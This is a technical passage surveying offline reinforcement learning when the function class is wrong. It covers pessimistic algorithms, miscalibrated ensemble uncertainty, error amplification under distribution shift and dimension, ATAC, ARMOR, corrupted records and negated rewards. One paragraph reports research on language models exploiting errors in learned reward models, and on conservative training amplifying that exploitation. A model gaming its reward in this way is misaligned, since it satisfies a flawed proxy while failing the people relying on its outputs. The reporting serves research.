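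Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make the same distinction for supervised learning in *Position*, where they argue that standard estimates of a model's uncertainty are incomplete because they capture variation between trained models but not bias. They divide the bias into approximation error, which arises when the class lacks the true function, and estimation bias, which comes from limited data and regularisation during training. Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, so their approximation error may be negligible, but the estimation bias remains. A pessimistic algorithm with a very flexible network can therefore have the same problem as the one with $\theta x$.

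Their demonstration uses an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement is the uncertainty estimate. The networks learn a function of one variable that is hard to fit on the left of its range, where the data have almost no noise. In that region the networks' predictions are systematically wrong, yet they disagree little, and the method attributes much of the error to noise in the data. Collecting more data removes the variation between models but not the approximation error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that model bias in general persists until somebody corrects the modelling assumptions.

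Several practical offline algorithms subtract ensemble disagreement from the reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests such a penalty in a system that learns a simulator of a four-legged robot from recorded data. If the disagreement measured the error correctly, the truth would lie within one predicted standard deviation of the forecast about 68% of the time, but for 100-step forecasts it did so 4.6% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the released code feeds the average prediction back to every network at each step. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. Even at one step, though, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied. The five networks also share most of their layers, so they can disagree only about information that those shared layers carry.

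The disagreement did rank the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, and rescaling can fix a penalty that is too small by a constant factor. But correct ranking is not always enough. In the tablet example, the penalty is also larger where the error is larger, yet no rescaling makes the rule choose one tablet. Singh studied one robot and trained no policy, so the reward lost to miscalibration is unknown.

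*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found that ensemble disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. It also compared five sizes of a learned simulator on a simulated running task. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how actions change the state, and its return collapsed. These are correlations across five related models and don't test offline pessimism, but they show that a good fit to recorded rewards can coexist with bad decisions.

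Similarly, a language model trained with a learned reward model may exploit errors in the reward. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that even ensembles of reward models with different pretraining don't eliminate this, because all members share some failures. If every member overrates the same answer, even the lowest score is too high. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models can even amplify such exploitation during later online training. That training keeps the policy close to a reference model instead of computing lower bounds on value, so the result is only loosely related to the theorems here.

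### How a shift in distribution amplifies a small error

In the tablet example, the best function in $F$ is still wrong by 1/3 at both doses. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that even when the best function in a class has only small errors, least squares can choose a much worse one. They assume that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, and that the density ratio between the test and training distributions is at most $C$. The squared error of the best function is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ under any distribution, but least squares can have a squared test error arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$, even with infinite data and only two functions in the class.

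Least squares minimizes only the average error on the training data, so it can return a function whose error is concentrated in a rarely sampled region instead of one that is slightly wrong everywhere. A policy that spends all its time in that region then incurs the full error.

This affects pessimism too. Suppose 99% of records are of a common treatment worth 0.3, 1% are of a rare treatment worth 0, and $F$ contains two functions.

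| Function | Value of common treatment | Value of rare treatment | Mean squared error on the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even error | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Concentrated error | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0016 |

The function with the even error is never wrong by more than 0.05 and ranks the treatments correctly. Least squares prefers the other one, whose squared error for the rare treatment is 0.16, or 64 times larger than 0.0025. (It could have valued the rare treatment at anything below 0.5 and still won. At 0.5 the ratio would be 100, which is the density ratio of the policy that always gives the rare treatment.)

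For the version-space rule, the corrected losses are 0.0009 for the even function and 0 for the concentrated one. While the threshold is above 0.0009, both functions remain. The lower bounds are 0.30 for the common treatment and 0.05 for the rare one, so the rule correctly chooses the common treatment. Once the threshold falls below 0.0009, only the concentrated function remains. The rare treatment's lower bound rises to 0.40 while the common treatment's stays at 0.30, so the rule switches to the rare treatment, which is worthless. With the theorem's constants for a well-specified class and $\delta = 0.05$, the switch happens at about 680,000 records. Nearly 7,000 of these are for the rare treatment, and their average reward is close to 0.

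The choice was therefore correct with less data and is wrong with more. Both actions have thousands of records, so lack of coverage isn't the cause. The threshold allows a good function to fit worse than another only by the amount that statistical noise could explain, so with enough data it excludes even a function whose misspecification is small. Adding the theorem's $39\,\varepsilon_F$, here about 0.1, to the threshold would keep both functions.

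Amortila and colleagues also developed a regression method that avoids the factor $C$ when some function in the class is accurate everywhere. If the class is only known to contain a function that is accurate on average over the training data, no method that outputs a function from the class can avoid this amplification. For example, if the class contains only the concentrated function, the learner must output it.

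### How dimension amplifies a small error

Linear classes have a more explicit version of this effect. Suppose the true reward of action $a$ is $\phi(a)^\top\theta$ plus a deviation of at most $\varepsilon$, for some $\theta$. An argument from Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, applied to a fixed data distribution with unlimited records, gives

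$$\big|\phi(a)^\top\hat\theta - R(a)\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon\Big(1 + \sqrt{\phi(a)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(a)}\Big),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the least-squares estimate. In the tablet example, $\varepsilon$ is 1/3 and the square root is 2 for two tablets, so the bound is 1, exactly the error that occurred.

For large $n$, PEVI's penalty is about $\beta/\sqrt n$ times the same square root. This penalty shrinks as $n$ grows, but the misspecification error need not. Where the square root is large, the penalty is therefore guaranteed to cover the error only while $n$ is below roughly $(\beta/\varepsilon)^2$, which is a million records when $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

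The size of the square root depends on the data. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that under the best data distribution, the square root's largest value over all actions is exactly $\sqrt d$ for $d$ features. Even the best data can therefore leave an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Lattimore and colleagues use a nearly optimal distribution to choose about $4d\log\log d + 16$ actions to test, and guarantee finding an action within about $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes about 630 tests, and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.30, thirty times the error of the features.

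Doing much better can require testing almost every action. The proof uses the fact that a $d$-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Each action gets one of these directions as its feature vector, and one hidden action has reward 1 while all others have reward 0. The linear function whose weights equal the hidden action's feature vector is exactly right for that action and wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for the others. Although the features approximate the rewards this well, testing an action with reward 0 gives almost no information about which action has reward 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20,000 features, there can be about 70 billion such actions, and a learner needs about half that many tests on average.

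*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of construction for problems with $H$ steps. If the Q-functions of all policies are linear only up to an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, finding a nearly optimal policy can take a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, even if the learner knows the transitions and only the rewards are unknown.

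Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, reply that the features in the hard example are uninformative, although they approximate the rewards accurately in one sense. The paper also shows that the example violates the assumptions of earlier positive results. Du and colleagues maintain that the example is not pathological, because almost any choice of features makes the problem hard in their construction. These points are compatible because random features are typically uninformative about a reward placed on a single action. A practitioner's features may be much better than random ones, but a small uniform error doesn't prove that they are.

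These lower bounds are also less relevant to offline learning because they apply to a learner that doesn't know which states and actions to explore, and a dataset that covers the optimal policy supplies that information. Du and colleagues attribute the hardness to distribution mismatch and list bounded concentrability among the conditions that make learning feasible. The factor $\sqrt d$ carries over to offline data more directly, because it comes from the regression itself.

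Supervised learning doesn't have this problem. If the test points come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error of linear regression is of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$, so the dimension doesn't multiply the misspecification term. In discounted reinforcement learning the amplification is worse than in bandits. With a simulator and features that approximate every policy's Q-function within $\varepsilon$, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a loss of order

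$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 1,000 times $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants. An error of 0.001 in the features then permits a loss of about 1 out of a possible 10. Lattimore and colleagues believe the dependence on $\gamma$ can't be improved.

### The optimal approximation factors

Some of this amplification might come from poor algorithms. To find out how much is unavoidable, *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) studies how accurately linear functions of the state can estimate a fixed policy's value function from unlimited data. The approximation factor is an estimator's error divided by the error of the best linear function, so a factor of 1 means the estimator is as accurate as the class permits.

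The paper measures error in two norms. The $L_2(\mu)$ norm is the root-mean-square error over the data distribution, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest error in any state. The answer depends on the norm, on whether the data include every state, and on whether the learner sees the states themselves or only their features. A learner that sees only features can't tell apart states with the same features, which the paper calls aliasing.

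The factors use the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ of the LSTDQ matrix $A$, here with features of states instead of state-action pairs, and with feature vectors of length at most 1. The $L_2(\mu)$ results also use

$$\kappa = \frac{\gamma\,\lVert\Pi_\mu P\rVert_\mu}{\sigma_{\min}\big(\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2} A\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1/2}\big)}.$$

Here $P$ averages a function over next states, $\Pi_\mu$ returns the best linear fit under $\mu$, and $\lVert\Pi_\mu P\rVert_\mu$ is the largest factor by which applying $P$ and then $\Pi_\mu$ can multiply a function's $L_2(\mu)$ norm.

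| Data | Learner sees | Factor in $L_2(\mu)$ | Factor in $L_\infty$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May omit states | Features only | $\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ | $1 + (1+\gamma)/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ |
| May omit states | States and features | $\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ | $1 + (1+\gamma)/\sigma_{\min}(A)$ |
| Include every state | Features only | $\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}$ | $2/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Include every state | States and features | 1 | 1 |

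LSTD, the version of LSTDQ for state values, achieves the entries with $\kappa$ or $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. Even with infinite data, no estimator can improve on these entries by more than a constant factor in the worst case over problems with similar values of $\kappa$ or $\sigma_{\min}(A)$. This holds mainly when the amplification is large.

$\kappa$ can be large for two reasons. The numerator can be infinite if recorded states lead to states that the data omit, because the value of a recorded state then depends on unobserved rewards. The denominator can also be zero while the numerator is finite, which Amortila and colleagues prove with a five-state example in which the rewards of two unrecorded states are unknown. Every function in the linear class, up to a certain size, is the true value function for some choice of those rewards, so the data can't distinguish between them. Tilting the class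 slightly away from this set of possible value functions makes $\kappa$ finite, but $\kappa$ grows as the tilt shrinks.

The two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how large the effect is for LSTD. With rewards of −0.61 in $x_1$ and 0.19 in $x_2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are 1.1 and 1.9, which the linear class cannot represent. The best linear function, with $w = 1$, gives 1 and 2, an error of 0.1 in each state. With unlimited data spread equally over the two states, LSTD returns $w = 0.575$, and its error in $x_2$ is 0.75, which is 7.5 times that of the best linear function. At $\gamma = 0.84$, with rewards that keep the true values the same, the factor is 75, because $A$ is ten times closer to zero.

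This particular amplification is avoidable because the data include both states, and the two states have different features. A learner could estimate the transitions by counting and recover the true values exactly. When the data include every state but the learner sees only features, Amortila and colleagues achieve the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ by merging states with identical features and solving the merged process. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is 20, however small $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is. But the method needs more data as the number of distinct feature vectors grows, and it doesn't control the $L_2(\mu)$ factor.

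These factors apply to estimating a whole value function. Estimating one policy's return is easier, so its error may be smaller than the factors imply. The factors still matter for pessimism because $A$ and $P$ depend on the policy being evaluated. With the same class and dataset, the factor can be small for the comparator and enormous for another candidate, whose lower bound may then be invalid.

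## Which guarantees survive a wrong function class?

The guarantee for Bellman-consistent pessimism survives, but with an extra term that more data does not remove. For a comparator whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$, Xie and colleagues show that this term is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_{F,F})}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon_F$ measures the failure of realizability and $\varepsilon_{F,F}$ the failure of completeness. Other methods reduce the term or remove the factor $\sqrt C$, usually at the price of wider coverage or a weaker comparator.

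### How large the extra term is

If $C = 10$, both errors are 0.001, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards are at most 1, then, ignoring constant factors, the term is $\sqrt{0.02}/0.01 \approx 14$ out of a maximum return of 100. Both errors are mean squares, so 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03, which is tiny on a scale where values reach 100.

Much of the amplification comes from the horizon. A function whose Bellman error is 0.032 everywhere overestimates the return by $0.032/0.01 = 3.2$. The remaining factor of about 4.5 is $\sqrt{20}$, where 20 is the coverage coefficient of 10 multiplied by 2, because the bound adds two equal errors. To bring the term down to 1, both errors would have to fall to 0.000005.

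For a million functions, a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the statistical part of the bound also equals 14 at about 150 million tuples. Past that point, most of the bound comes from the error in the function class, and collecting more tuples of the same kind lowers the bound only a little.

The user also has to supply $\varepsilon_F$ to set the algorithm's threshold, but can't determine it from the data alone because it depends partly on state-action pairs missing from the data. If the value is too low, the version space can exclude every good approximation of $Q^\pi$. If it is too high, the version space keeps too many functions, and entering 0.01 instead of 0.001 raises the term from 14 to about 33. Xie and colleagues suggest that model selection might help, but leave the question to future work.

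The bound for PSPI, the tractable version, has an additional term, $\sqrt{C}\,\big(V_{\max}\varepsilon_F/(1-\gamma)^2\big)^{1/3}$, which is about 32 with the same numbers. Together, the two terms allow a loss of up to 46 out of 100.

### Adding a known error to the penalty

PEVI's proof works with any penalty that bounds the regression error, so a user who knows how wrong the class is can add that amount to the penalty. Adding at most $\zeta$ at each of $H$ steps increases the bound on the loss by at most $2H\zeta$.

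But the addition has to cover the error after amplification. In the earlier example, the two treatments were worth 0.3 and 0 and had 99% and 1% of the records. One function in the class was within $\varepsilon = 0.05$ of the truth for both, but least squares selected another that valued the rare treatment at 0.40. Subtracting 0.05 from each estimate gives 0.25 for the common treatment and 0.35 for the rare one, so the rule still picks the worthless treatment.

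With unlimited data, the mean squared error of least squares is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so its error for an action with a share $p$ of the records is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. This bound is 0.05 for the common treatment and 0.5 for the rare one. Subtracting it from each estimate gives 0.25 and −0.10, so the rule chooses correctly. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this one doesn't shrink as records accumulate.

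The same remedy fails for the tablets, where the class contained only rewards proportional to the dose. The misspecification there is 1/3, for which the regression bound of Lattimore and colleagues allows an error of up to 0.67 for one tablet and 1 for two. The lower bounds become −0.17 and 0. Both bounds are valid, but the rule still gives two tablets, and the guarantee is too loose to rule this out.

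*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) analyses online learning with a known error level $\zeta$. The objective, common in the fine-tuning of language models, is the expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, which measures how far the learned policy has moved. Because the learner collects its own data, it adds $\zeta$ to an exploration bonus rather than to a penalty. The paper assumes that, at every step, some function in the class is within $\zeta$ of the backup the algorithm needs at all state-action pairs. That backup already includes the next step's bonus, so the assumption resembles the closure that PEVI needs for penalised functions.

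Over $T$ episodes, their bound on the total loss is of order

$$\eta H^2 D + \eta H^3\, T\zeta^2$$

up to logarithms, where $D$ measures the complexity of the class. The error enters as a square because, near the optimum of a regularised objective, a small mistake in the values costs only in proportion to its square. With $H = 10$, $\eta = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 per episode out of a possible 10. It grows with $\eta$, so the advantage disappears as the regularisation weakens.

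The one-step version of this bound is too strong as stated, because its misspecification term is $\eta\zeta^2$ per round, with no factor for the dimension. For example, take Lattimore and colleagues' problem of one rewarding action hidden among $e^{100}$, with a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 200$. The regularised optimum is worth 0.5. A learner that has made $10^{15}$ attempts has almost certainly not found the action, so it earns about 0 and its average loss is about 0.5. With enough features, $\zeta$ can be 0.001, and the stated bound then allows an average loss of only about 0.0002, up to a constant. The problem seems to be the bonus multiplier, which doesn't grow with the regularisation constant, although the theorem sets that constant to at least $T\zeta^2$. A multiplier large enough to cover the regression error would make the complexity measure a factor of the $T\zeta^2$ term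 again.

Hong and colleagues propose a wrapper for unknown $\zeta$ that runs the algorithm with a range of guesses and selects among them. An offline learner cannot collect new rewards to guide that selection.

### Ignoring the records where functions agree

For the two treatments, the worse function won because of a small advantage on 99% of the records. Disagreement-based regression, which Amortila and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes that advantage by ignoring records on which two functions nearly agree. It chooses

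$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{g\in F}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\big\}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big],$$

with $\tau = 3\varepsilon$, when some function in $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere.

For the treatments, $\tau$ is 0.15. The two functions value the common treatment at 0.35 and 0.30, so the method discards the records of that treatment. They value the rare treatment at 0.05 and 0.40, so the method compares them on its records, where their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.16. The method selects the first function, whose greedy policy chooses the common treatment.

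This works in general because of the triangle inequality. Let $\bar f$ be the function that is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Wherever $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by at least $2\varepsilon$, $f$ is at least $\varepsilon$ from the truth, and so no closer than $\bar f$ is. A bad function therefore can't offset its large errors by being more accurate than $\bar f$ on other records that remain. Where $f$ and $\bar f$ nearly agree, $f$ is already accurate enough.

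If the density ratio between the test and training distributions is at most $C$, the squared test error is at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The constant 17 comes from adding $(4\varepsilon)^2$, from points where $\hat f$ is within $4\varepsilon$ of the truth, and $\varepsilon^2$ from the rest. The comparable limit for least squares is of order $C\varepsilon^2$, so the new guarantee helps mainly when $C$ is well above 17. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the constant to 10, but with a slower statistical rate. They can also choose $\tau$ from the data when $\varepsilon$ is unknown, with nearly the same guarantee.

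For offline reinforcement learning, they put the same filter into the algorithm that minimises the corrected Bellman loss, and then act greedily. The loss against the optimal policy is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.032$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is 3.2 for any $C$. The unfiltered algorithm has the term $\varepsilon\sqrt C/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 10 when $C = 10$.

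The theorem isn't for a pessimistic algorithm, and it requires the data to cover every policy that is greedy for some function in $F$. It measures misspecification, in both realizability and completeness, by the largest error at any state-action pair. It still gives no guarantee for the tablet example, because the data include no patient taking two tablets and the density ratio is therefore infinite. The filter also makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues say the method doesn't appear computationally tractable.

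An algorithm can avoid the amplification if density ratios are bounded. But if only the ratio of squared errors is bounded, as with coverage of the feature directions in a linear class, an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even with infinite data. Amortila and colleagues prove this lower bound by extending those of Du, Lattimore and others to offline data. The refined coefficients that made coverage look better than density ratios did therefore give less protection when the function class is wrong.

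### Comparing with the policy that produced the data

A less ambitious goal is to do no worse than the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which generated the data. If $\mu$ is the occupancy of $\pi_b$, then $\pi_b$ has a coverage coefficient of 1, and a corollary of Xie and colleagues' theorem reduces the misspecification term to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_{F,F}}/(1-\gamma)$. With the numbers used above, this is 4.5 instead of 14. The algorithm could still do worse than $\pi_b$ by that much, and it still needs $\varepsilon_F$ to set its threshold.

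ATAC, which Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, builds the comparison into the objective. It scores a policy by a pessimistic estimate of its advantage over $\pi_b$. Define

$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big], \qquad \mathcal E(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_\mu\big[(f-T^\pi f)^2\big],$$

and let $f_\pi$ be the function in $F$ that minimises $L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f)$, for some $\beta \ge 0$. The score of $\pi$ is $L(\pi,f_\pi)$, and ATAC picks the policy with the highest score. With unlimited data, the proof that this policy is at least as good as $\pi_b$ takes five steps.

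1. For any $\pi$, $(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big)=L(\pi,Q^\pi)$. This is another telescoping sum, taken along the path of $\pi_b$.
2. $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, so adding $\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,Q^\pi)$ to the right-hand side changes nothing.
3. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, the result is at least $L(\pi,f_\pi)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f_\pi)$, because $f_\pi$ minimises this sum over $F$. This is the step that needs realizability.
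4. Squared errors are never negative, so $(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\big)$ is at least the score $L(\pi,f_\pi)$.
5. The score of $\pi_b$ is exactly 0, because $f(s,\pi_b)$ and $f(s,a)$ have the same average under $\mu$ for every $f$. If $\pi_b$ is a candidate, the chosen policy scores at least 0 and by step 4 is no worse than $\pi_b$.

The argument doesn't assume completeness, and it holds for every $\beta$. The finite-sample version doesn't assume completeness either, and its error vanishes as long as $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of records and the policy optimisation succeeds. At $\beta = 0$ the algorithm ignores the rewards and imitates the behaviour policy.

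Step 5 holds even if every function in $F$ is wrong, so the behaviour policy never scores too low. But another policy can score too high when step 3 fails. Suppose the doctor in the tablet example always gave one tablet, and $F$ contains the functions $\theta x$ with $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5. The score of two tablets is $f(2)-f(1)=\theta$, where $\theta$ minimises $\theta+\beta(\theta-0.5)^2$. For $\beta = 10$ the score is 0.45, so ATAC switches to two tablets and loses 0.5. For $\beta$ up to 1 the minimiser is 0, and the two doses tie.

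The general bounds show the same dependence on $\beta$. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, misspecification permits a shortfall against the behaviour policy of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_F}+\beta\,\varepsilon_F}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon_F = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted shortfall is 3.2 at $\beta = 0$ and 13 at $\beta = 100$. The theoretical choice of $\beta$ for competing with other covered policies is larger, about 460 for these numbers with unlimited data, which raises the permitted shortfall to about 50. An ATAC user who doubts the function class therefore has a reason to keep $\beta$ small, which leaves the learned policy closer to imitation.

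The policy class can be wrong too. Neither ATAC nor any competing algorithm improved on the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ on benchmark datasets of human demonstrations for a robot hand, or on related datasets that include cloned behaviour. In the pen-twirling task with human data, the behaviour policy scored 208 and the final ATAC policy scored 53. Cheng and colleagues suspect that $\pi_b$ was not in the policy class, because a person's next action may depend on more than the current state. Step 5 would then fail, even if $F$ contained every Q-function the proof requires.

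ARMOR (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*) uses models of the environment instead of value functions, and any reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the user supplies instead of the behaviour policy. It chooses the policy that maximises the smallest value of $J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ among the models $M$ that fit the data. The reference policy always scores 0, so if it is a candidate and the true model is among those that fit the data, the chosen policy is no worse than the reference, even if the data don't cover the reference.

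In an example used to illustrate ARMOR, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always moves right. An ordinary pessimistic algorithm goes left, the only direction with known rewards. ARMOR has to consider a plausible model in which going right gives a high reward. In that model, it can match the reference policy only by going right too.

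Bhardwaj and colleagues only sketch the case where the true model is missing from the class. The user has to widen the set of plausible models, and the guarantee weakens by an error that depends on how close the nearest model is to the true one. That error can be large. If the nearest model's transition probabilities are off by 0.001 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), its estimate of one policy's return can be wrong by $0.001 \times 100/0.01 = 10$ out of 100, and the comparison involves two policies.

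Total variation may also be the wrong measure. ARMOR scores models by their likelihood. If a model gives probability 0 to an outcome that occurs once in a thousand transitions, its likelihood drops to 0 when that outcome appears in the data, although its total variation error is only 0.001. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest bounding the difference in log-probabilities instead. If that difference is at most 0.01, the nearest model's log-likelihood can still fall below the true model's by up to about $0.01^2$ per record on average. This adds up to 100 over a million records, while a well-specified class of a million models needs an allowance of order $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta) \approx 17$ at $\delta = 0.05$, so the allowance for a misspecified class has to grow with the dataset.

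### Corrupted records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers a correct function class with corrupted data, where an adversary rewrites a fraction $\rho$ of the tuples from a linear MDP with $d$ features. The paper proves that a loss of order $d\rho$ is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the adversary changes only rewards. Robust versions of least-squares value iteration come close to this limit, both with and without full coverage.

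A bandit with 20 equally sampled arms illustrates the factor $d$. An adversary who controls 1% of all records can use them all to corrupt a fifth of one arm's data, which can shift that arm's average reward by 0.2. The prediction error averaged over all 20 arms would change far less, but a policy may choose the corrupted arm every time.

Without full coverage, the algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown $\rho$. Suppose that out of a million records, 990,000 are of treatment A, with an average reward of 0.6, and 10,000 are of treatment B, with an average of 0.9. If the data are clean, B is better, and 10,000 records are ample evidence. If an adversary controls 1% of the data, every record of B could be false and B could be worthless. Without $\rho$, a learner must risk either losing 0.3 by choosing A when the data are clean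 or losing 0.6 by choosing B when it is worthless.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, need coverage of only a single policy. They measure corruption by its total over the dataset, $\zeta$, which the algorithm again has to know. Their method gives less weight to records where uncertainty is high, because a corrupted record does the most damage where there are few others. For linear MDPs, corruption adds a term of order $\zeta d/n$ to the loss, whose dependence on corruption matches the known lower bound.

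That bound also gives a rough estimate of the error due to misspecification. If the true process differs from a linear one by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, one can treat each record as slightly corrupted. The total corruption is then of order $n\varepsilon$, so the extra term in the bound is of order $d\varepsilon$ and does not shrink with more data.

### Wrong rewards

Offline algorithms sometimes do well even when every reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in benchmark datasets with zeros or with the negatives of the true rewards. On many of these datasets, the algorithms still learned good and safe policies. Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism, which gives the learner an incentive to stay where it has data over the long term, and data that often contain mostly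 sensible behaviour.

The clinic example from the start shows both the effect and its limits. Suppose the doctors gave High patients only the full dose, and the recorded rewards are negated, so each Normal day is recorded as −1 and the full-dose policy is worth −9. With a sufficiently flexible function class, the lower bound for the untried half dose is −10, the lowest possible value. The pessimistic algorithm therefore chooses the full dose, whose true return is 9.

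If the records also include half doses for High patients, the algorithm learns that patients who stay High incur no penalty under the negated rewards. It then gives the half dose every day and earns a true return of 0. The good result in the first case came from the narrow data.

The paper's theorem has a corresponding condition on the data distribution. A learner who stays within the data must do nearly as well as possible under every reward in a given class, which need not include the true reward. This can hold when longer recorded episodes come from better policies, as in simulated walking tasks where an episode ends if the robot falls. The result also depends on pessimism giving low values to unrecorded actions. With the class of functions proportional to the dose, pessimism didn't give two tablets a low value, so a wrong function class can remove this protection too.

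### Misspecification and coverage together

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2025 survey, states that no sharp theory yet describes how misspecification, sample size and coverage jointly determine the loss. It also reports that no tractable pessimistic algorithm is both robust to model error and adaptive to coverage quality, and lists this gap among the field's frontier problems. Hong and colleagues' analysis is more recent, but it concerns online learning.

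The errors interact because misspecification changes which policy the algorithm selects, and therefore where an error does harm. The survey's explanation, that misspecification changes which states matter for the optimal policy, isn't quite right, since the optimal policy depends only on the environment. Xie and colleagues' bound combines all three quantities, but no matching lower bound shows that its dependence on them is the best possible.

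Part of the problem may be easier than the survey suggests. This sketch adds the filter from disagreement-based regression to the version-space algorithm. For each policy $\pi$, the algorithm keeps a function $f$ only if no $g$ in $F$ predicts $f$'s targets clearly better on the records where $f$ and $g$ differ by at least $3\varepsilon$. The assumptions are that, for every candidate policy, $F$ contains a function with Bellman error at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and a function within $\varepsilon$ of each backup.

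The function with small Bellman error survives the filter, so no policy's score exceeds its true return by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Any other surviving function can have a Bellman error above $4\varepsilon$ only on a small share of the data, and that share shrinks as $n$ grows. Because the data cover the comparator, the share is also small under the comparator's occupancy. The comparator's score is therefore too low by at most order $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ plus a statistical term proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. Coverage of the comparator alone would then be enough to remove the factor $\sqrt C$ from the misspecification term.

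This would still require searching over all policies and pairs of functions, which is as intractable as the original methods. It also assumes a known bound on the error at every state-action pair, including those missing from the data.

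## Can the assumptions be checked, and do practical algorithms meet them?

A dataset can sometimes disprove an assumption but can rarely prove one. The table covers the case where the user has plenty of records and knows the action probabilities of the policy $\pi$ under study.

| Assumption | Failures the records reveal | Failures they leave hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\Sigma_\mu$ has no tiny eigenvalue | All | None |
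| The LSTDQ matrix $A$ has no tiny singular value | All | None |
| $C_\pi$ is moderate | The actions $\pi$ takes in starting states are rare in the data | $\pi$ later reaches states missing from the data |
| $F$ is complete on the data | Another class predicts some function's targets better than $F$ does | The better class is one that nobody tried |
| $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ | Every function in $F$ violates the Bellman equation on the data | The functions are wrong only at missing pairs |

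$\Sigma_\mu$ and $A$ are averages over the records, so anyone can estimate them, and both are worth estimating. In Amortila, Jiang and Xie's two-state example, the feature covariance gives no sign of a problem, but $A$ is zero, which correctly indicates that the data can't determine the value. Neither matrix shows whether $Q^\pi$ is linear. In the tablet example, where every record is of one tablet, both equal 1, yet the fitted function is wrong by 1 at two tablets.

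The density ratio depends on $d^\pi$, which in turn depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. The learner can estimate the ratio using a class of candidate ratios, but that class must also be realizable. One diagnostic for estimated ratios $w$ is the effective sample size, $n$ times the squared mean of $w$ divided by the mean of $w^2$. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, suggest discarding estimates whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of $n$.

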